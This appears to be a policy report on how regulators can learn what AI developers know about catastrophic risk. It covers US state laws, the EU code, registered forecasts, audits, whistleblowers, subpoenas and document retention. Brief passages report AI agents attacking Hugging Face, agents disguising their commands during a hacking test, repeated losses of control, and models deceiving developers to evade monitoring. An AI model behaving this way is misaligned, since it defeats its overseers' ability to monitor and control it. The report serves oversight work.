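A developer's own files are usually the best evidence of whether it is honestly unsure, but the overseers of tobacco and oil companies saw such files very late. Brown & Williamson's papers leaked about forty years after the company had identified carcinogens in smoke. Boulder sued the oil companies in 2018, and the case has still not gone to trial. Erie Meyer, a former chief technologist at the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, wants regulators to ask AI companies what executives knew and when, the question that mattered for tobacco (Meyer (2026), in *It’s Time to Hold AI Companies Liable*). New laws in three American states and a European code of practice may give overseers some of this information sooner.

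### Eight ways to learn what a company knows

| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses | How a company could comply and reveal little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | The thresholds and precautions the company has committed itself to | What staff expect the next model to do | Describe its procedures in general terms |
| Incident reports | Failures that have already happened | Near misses, and harm below the legal threshold | Decide that an event does not meet the definition |
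| Registered forecasts | What the company expected, and when | Anything nobody asked it to forecast | Give ranges too wide to be wrong |
| Independent audits | Whether internal records support public statements | Anything outside the audit's scope | Let auditors read files but not copy them |
| Evaluators inside the company | Tests nobody ran and doubts nobody wrote down | Projects that nobody mentions to them | Choose which dates and questions they examine |
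| Whistleblowers | Warnings that managers ignored | Anything staff do not know or dare not report | Divide up the work so that few people see all of it |
| Subpoenas | Documents an agency knows to ask for | Documents it does not know exist | Send public material and heavily redacted messages |
| Discovery | The widest range of papers, and testimony under oath | Anything deleted or legally privileged | Delay, or settle before handing much over |

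The methods have different weaknesses, so one can make up for another's. For example, a subpoena works much better once a whistleblower has told the agency which document to ask for.

### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is the only one of the three state laws already in force. It applies to "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10^26 calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model is dangerous and what they do if it is. With each new model they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders took part. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but they do not have to forecast anything.

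The provision closest to this report's subject bans any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk". It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a developer's sincerity alone is not enough.

Suppose an executive says publicly that nobody can know whether the company's next model could escape its control and cause a disaster, while an internal team puts the chance at 90%. If the executive never asked the team, he may have spoken in good faith, but a court could easily find that it was unreasonable not to ask. The state could then win without proving that anyone meant to deceive, a much lighter burden than the government had in the tobacco case. The exemption also gives a developer a reason to investigate before making public claims, because a company that skipped an obvious test would struggle to argue that its ignorance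 was reasonable.

The law's definition of "catastrophic risk" narrows the ban. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model helping to create or release a weapon such as a biological one, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. The ban therefore appears not to cover false statements about how well a model helps human criminals hack.

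A developer could also use the word "foreseeable" to argue that a danger was never a catastrophic risk under the statute, because nobody could have foreseen it. But courts usually ask what a reasonable person could have foreseen, so a developer's own failure to look should not be enough to make a danger unforeseeable.

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only large developers face it. According to a California State Assembly committee paper, late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption. In an earlier example, safeguards cost a developer $5 million. If one false statement let the developer avoid buying them, and it had an even chance of being caught, the expected fine would be only $500,000. Under the original maximum, it would have been $5 million, the same as the cost of the safeguards.

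New York and Illinois copied the ban and the exemption in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
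|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | Already in force | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| False statements about catastrophic risk | Banned, unless in good faith and reasonable | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | Yes |
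| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York, in the bill the Senate passed |
| Forecasts of future capabilities | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The incident reports will miss many early warnings. Under all three laws, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face apparently injured nobody. Some of them disguised their commands during a hacking test, so OpenAI and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether the law required a report. Most of the at least 80 losses of control that California says OpenAI admitted would probably not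 qualify.

California's drafters had considered broader reporting requirements. According to the California State Assembly paper, late amendments limited some categories to incidents that result in harm. The change spares developers from reporting every odd thing a model does, but it removes the reports that would be most useful for showing that a later accident was foreseeable.

### Asking for forecasts in advance

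A registered forecast is a dated prediction that a company files with an outside party before anyone knows the result. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes close to requiring one. Developers can choose to follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that do must sort serious risks into tiers and estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but they must justify it and state their assumptions and uncertainties.

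The developer must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework containing these estimates within five business days of confirming it. Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed. The AI Office will therefore have a record of how the developer's expectations changed, and could notice if the developer told everyone else that no such estimate was possible.

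The estimates could still be nearly useless. Developers define most of the tiers themselves, so a developer that wanted to reveal little could set the next tier very high and predict that it would arrive "between 2027 and 2035". It may also rely on forecasts it produced jointly with other companies, which could hide a disagreement between its own staff and the industry average. The code treats information about future plans as subject to change, which is fair to honest forecasters but also makes it easier to be careless. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a sample framework from the evaluation group METR, includes a section for these timelines that developers can use as a model.

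An overseer would learn more from a forecast of a particular test result, such as the share of an outside tester's hacking tasks that the next model will complete. New York may be able to require such forecasts without a new law. The RAISE Act lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services consider additional reporting requirements that help safety and transparency. A developer might challenge a rule that went far beyond the disclosures the act lists, however.

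A developer worried about revealing trade secrets could submit a "hash" of the forecast instead of the forecast. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a document. Nobody can reconstruct a long document from its hash, but anyone who later receives the document can recalculate the hash and see whether the developer has changed a word. Someone could guess a forecast that said only "60%" by hashing every possible number, so the developer would need to add random text before calculating the hash.

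A developer could also cheat by filing eleven sealed forecasts, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and later opening only the most accurate one. The registry must therefore number the forecasts and require the developer to open all of them.

A developer may understate its forecasts if high ones trigger expensive requirements. Suppose it privately gives a dangerous skill a 70% chance of appearing. On the Brier score, where lower is better, it can expect 0.21 if it reports 70% and 0.30 if it reports 40%, so it has a reason to report honestly if only the score matters. But if any forecast above 50% obliges it to buy safeguards for $5 million, it may well accept the worse score. If it did this for ten such skills, about seven would appear instead of the four it had predicted. If the 40% forecasts were correct, seven or more would appear only about 5% of the time, but the overseer would have to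 wait for all ten results to see this. She would do better to base expensive requirements on tests that outsiders run, and use the forecasts mainly to judge the developer's honesty.

### Auditors, evaluators and whistleblowers

From 2028, large developers covered by the Illinois law must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks compliance with the whole section on frameworks, including its ban on false statements. To do this properly, an auditor would have to compare what the developer said about catastrophic risk with its records. The law grants access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, which could arguably include internal forecasts.

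But the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Although it cannot make the payment depend on the result, and neither side can have a financial interest in the other, an auditor may still hope to be hired again. The developer can also require the auditor to read documents on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. There are good security reasons for this, but an auditor who cannot take notes will find it hard to compare a forecast from March with a press release from October. The state then receives a redacted copy of the report.

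Both of the other states considered requiring audits, but neither did. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier draft of SB 53 delayed audits until 2030 so that the small industry of AI auditors could grow. The final law does not require them. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators also removed an audit requirement from New York's bill. If California was right that there are too few auditors, the first Illinois audits may be shallow.

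Evaluators who work inside a company can ask why nobody ran a cheap test and can speak to the engineer who proposed it. None of the three state laws requires companies to host such evaluators. Permanent evaluators would be harder to steer than the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who concentrated on a week that OpenAI chose. However, they might come to depend on the company's goodwill.

Employees can already see inside the company, and California protects those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people in the company, and need only reasonable cause to believe what they report. A false statement about catastrophic risk breaches SB 53, so a forecaster who sees her company publicly deny what her team has predicted could report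 it. If the company punishes her and she shows that her report contributed, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway.

A salesperson who saw the same contradiction would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The late amendments also dropped contractors, who may do much of a developer's testing. Both California and Illinois require that staff be able to report anonymously inside the company and receive monthly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes these as ways the Illinois protections go beyond California's.

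Bommasani and colleagues had recommended whistleblower protection and incident reporting to California, and SB 53 includes both. They also suggested a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for outsiders who test a company's models in good faith. SB 53 does not provide one, so an independent researcher who finds a hidden capability may still have to worry about being sued.

Insiders can also reveal that a company has not kept its promises. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on AI safety. Meyer cites reporting by The New Yorker that the team received only 1% or 2%, and that Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, said the original figure had "never been realistic". OpenAI may still have made the pledge honestly, since Murati's remark does not show what she or anyone else thought in 2023. But if the company had registered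 the pledge with an outside party and reported the team's share of computing power every quarter, an overseer could have asked about the shortfall within months.

### Compelling a company to answer

A voluntary US framework from June 2026 provides for federal access to developers' models. This access works well against strategic ignorance, because officials can run tests that a developer has avoided. It does less to address concealment, since testing a model does not show what its developer predicted or told investors. A developer can also withdraw from the framework, perhaps when its results become embarrassing.

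The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US law against deceptive business practices, sent demands to AI developers in 2026. An agency that can compel documents and testimony does not have to wait for an injured person to sue. The commission mostly protects consumers, so its powers are better suited to a misleading claim made to customers than to one made only to a safety regulator.

A subpoena may produce very little, as California says happened with its subpoena to OpenAI. An agency can ask a court to enforce a subpoena, but that takes time, and the agency has to describe documents it has never seen. The company may challenge a request for "all documents about safety" as too broad, but narrowing it to "the March forecast" would leave out the one from April.

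Discovery can uncover the most records, because lawyers can use one document to find the next. But it requires a lawsuit that a judge allows to proceed, which usually means harm has already occurred. Only the attorney general can sue for violations of the New York law, and the bill the Illinois Senate passed has the same rule. An injured person would have to sue under some other law to get the files.

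### Privilege, deletion and secrecy

Attorney-client privilege can keep some documents from an overseer, and a developer facing a dozen lawsuits has a legitimate need for it. The privilege protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts. If an engineer emails a test result to a company lawyer, the email may be privileged, but the developer cannot use that to hide the result. Because a company may claim privilege without grounds, as the cigarette makers did, an overseer should ask for a list of every withheld document, with its date, author, recipients and general subject. If the list shows that lawyers received every forecast of hacking ability and almost no other forecasts, the overseer has a good reason to ask a judge to review the withheld documents.

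Deletion is harder to undo. If staff discuss a forecast in January on a chat system that erases messages after 30 days, and the company releases the model in June, the discussion will have been gone for months before anyone outside has a reason to ask for it. A company may delete messages to protect privacy or limit what a hacker could steal, and it generally has to preserve them only once it can expect a lawsuit or investigation. Philip Morris was fined because its staff deleted emails after a court had ordered the company to keep them.

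The state laws barely deal with this. They require developers to keep whatever they redact from a published document for five years, and Illinois adds the full audit report, but they don't require developers to keep forecasts or messages. The European Commission code notes that information leading up to a serious incident may be scattered or overwritten before a company becomes aware of it. The simplest remedy is for the overseer, on the day a developer first tells her that something cannot be known, to demand that it preserve its records.

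Secrecy is often justified. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could teach someone else to do it, and a rival would pay well for a developer's training plans. All three state laws allow redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but the developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. An overseer usually doesn't need the most dangerous details. To check whether a developer expected its model to pass a hacking test, she needs the forecast, its date and the names of those who received it, but not the commands the model used.

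### Should the law protect honest forecasts?

If a written warning can later make a company lose a lawsuit, its managers may teach staff not to write warnings down. This is Wagner's "penalty for knowledge" applied to emails. Suppose a frank forecast is worth $2 million to a developer because engineers can fix problems earlier. If there is a 10% chance of an accident, and the forecast would add $30 million to the damages, writing it has an expected cost of $3 million. The company does better if nobody writes the forecast, but then the overseer has no record to obtain and engineers lose the chance to fix the problems earlier.

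Under a safe harbour, an honest forecast could not be used against the company that made it. Some rules already offer a little of this protection. The European code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the good-faith exemption in the state laws protects a reasonable forecast that turns out to be wrong. Readers commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* discussed whether penalising false statements would make developers say less about catastrophic risk. One thought the penalty would do more good than harm as long as the law also required sufficiently detailed statements. That seems right, because companies would otherwise avoid the penalty by staying silent.

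The case against a safe harbour is that the same document can be evidence of honesty or guilt, depending on what the company did next. A broad safe harbour would reward a company that wrote a warning and then ignored it. If one had covered internal warnings in 1969, the government might have been unable to use what Helmut Wakeham told Philip Morris executives about smokers' babies. An AI developer could file a forecast that its agents would probably escape, run the test without watching them, and then prevent the victims from citing the forecast.

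A narrower rule could protect a company from liability for a forecast only if it lodged the forecast promptly, acted reasonably on it and said nothing inconsistent in public. In the example, the developer would then write the forecast if it thought the chance of a court wrongly refusing this protection was below two-thirds, since two-thirds of $3 million is the $2 million that the forecast is worth. The rule would also let the overseer read the forecast and order a test. It would not satisfy a company that distrusts juries, and lawyers could dispute what "acted reasonably" means, but it keeps most of the benefit of candour without giving up the best evidence of deceit.

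### Reading what arrives

An overseer who wins access may receive far more than she can read. The tobacco and other industry papers at the University of California, San Francisco, alone run to about 150 million pages. In *INDRA*, Akselrad and Proctor (2026) describe an AI tool they built to search these papers along with archives on chemicals and tobacco advertising. Proctor, a historian, has testified against cigarette companies. The tool runs on Anthropic's Claude, so an overseer investigating Anthropic would want a tool built on a different model.

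Ordinary chatbots can invent quotations, particularly from documents they partly memorized in training but have not been given. An invented quotation from a company's files could ruin a fraud case. INDRA therefore restricts the model to documents the researcher has selected, and a conventional program without AI checks every quotation against the scanned text. Claims that the program cannot trace to the documents are labeled as the model's background knowledge. In preliminary tests, Akselrad and Proctor found that these safeguards significantly reduced invented and wrongly attributed material, compared with Claude Sonnet 5 given the same documents. When they loaded more documents, the unaided model gave wrong answers confidently, whereas INDRA declined to answer when it was uncertain.

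The check confirms that the quoted words are in the file, but not that they mean what they seem to. The Massachusetts attorney general accurately quoted Exxon's 1980 forecast about nuclear holocaust but left out the part that changed its meaning. Scanning errors can also make a genuine quotation fail the check. The tool can read at most 500,000 of the archive's roughly 400 billion tokens in a session, so any report that a company never discussed a risk applies only to the documents the researcher chose.

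Akselrad and Proctor also warn about "eavescasting", their word for writing a memo with future legal discovery in mind. An AI developer's staff know the tobacco story and may write reassuring emails for a judge to find. An overseer should give more weight to records that staff needed for their work, such as test logs, budgets and requests for computing power, because a developer would waste money by planning a project around a forecast nobody believed.

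### A model request for documents

The request below follows up one claim. An overseer with legal powers could attach it to a subpoena, and one without them could still learn something by seeing which items the developer refuses to answer.

> On 1 March you told us that nobody can know whether your next model will be able to break into a company's network. Please stop deleting related messages today, and send us the records listed below by 31 March, covering the twelve months before your statement and the time since. If you have nothing under an item, say so and tell us where you looked. We will come to your offices to read anything that could help an attacker. A named officer of the company should sign your reply.
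>
> 1. Every forecast of the model's hacking ability by your staff or contractors, with its date and author, including forecasts that proved wrong.
> 2. The results of every hacking test on this model, on partly trained versions of it and on your last three models, with the number of runs, the computing budget and the tools the model had in each test.
> 3. Every proposal for a hacking test that you did not run, with its estimated cost and your reason for not running it.
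> 4. Everything you told your board, investors, insurers and largest customers about the model's hacking ability.
> 5. Budgets for safeguards, security and computing power that assumed a particular level of hacking ability.
> 6. Reports of models evading your controls, including those that caused no harm.
> 7. The name of each person who drafted or approved the statement of 1 March, and a list of the documents above that each of them had received.
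> 8. Your rules for deleting messages, and a description of any relevant records you have deleted.
> 9. A list of every document you are withholding, with its date, author, recipients, general subject and your reason for withholding it.
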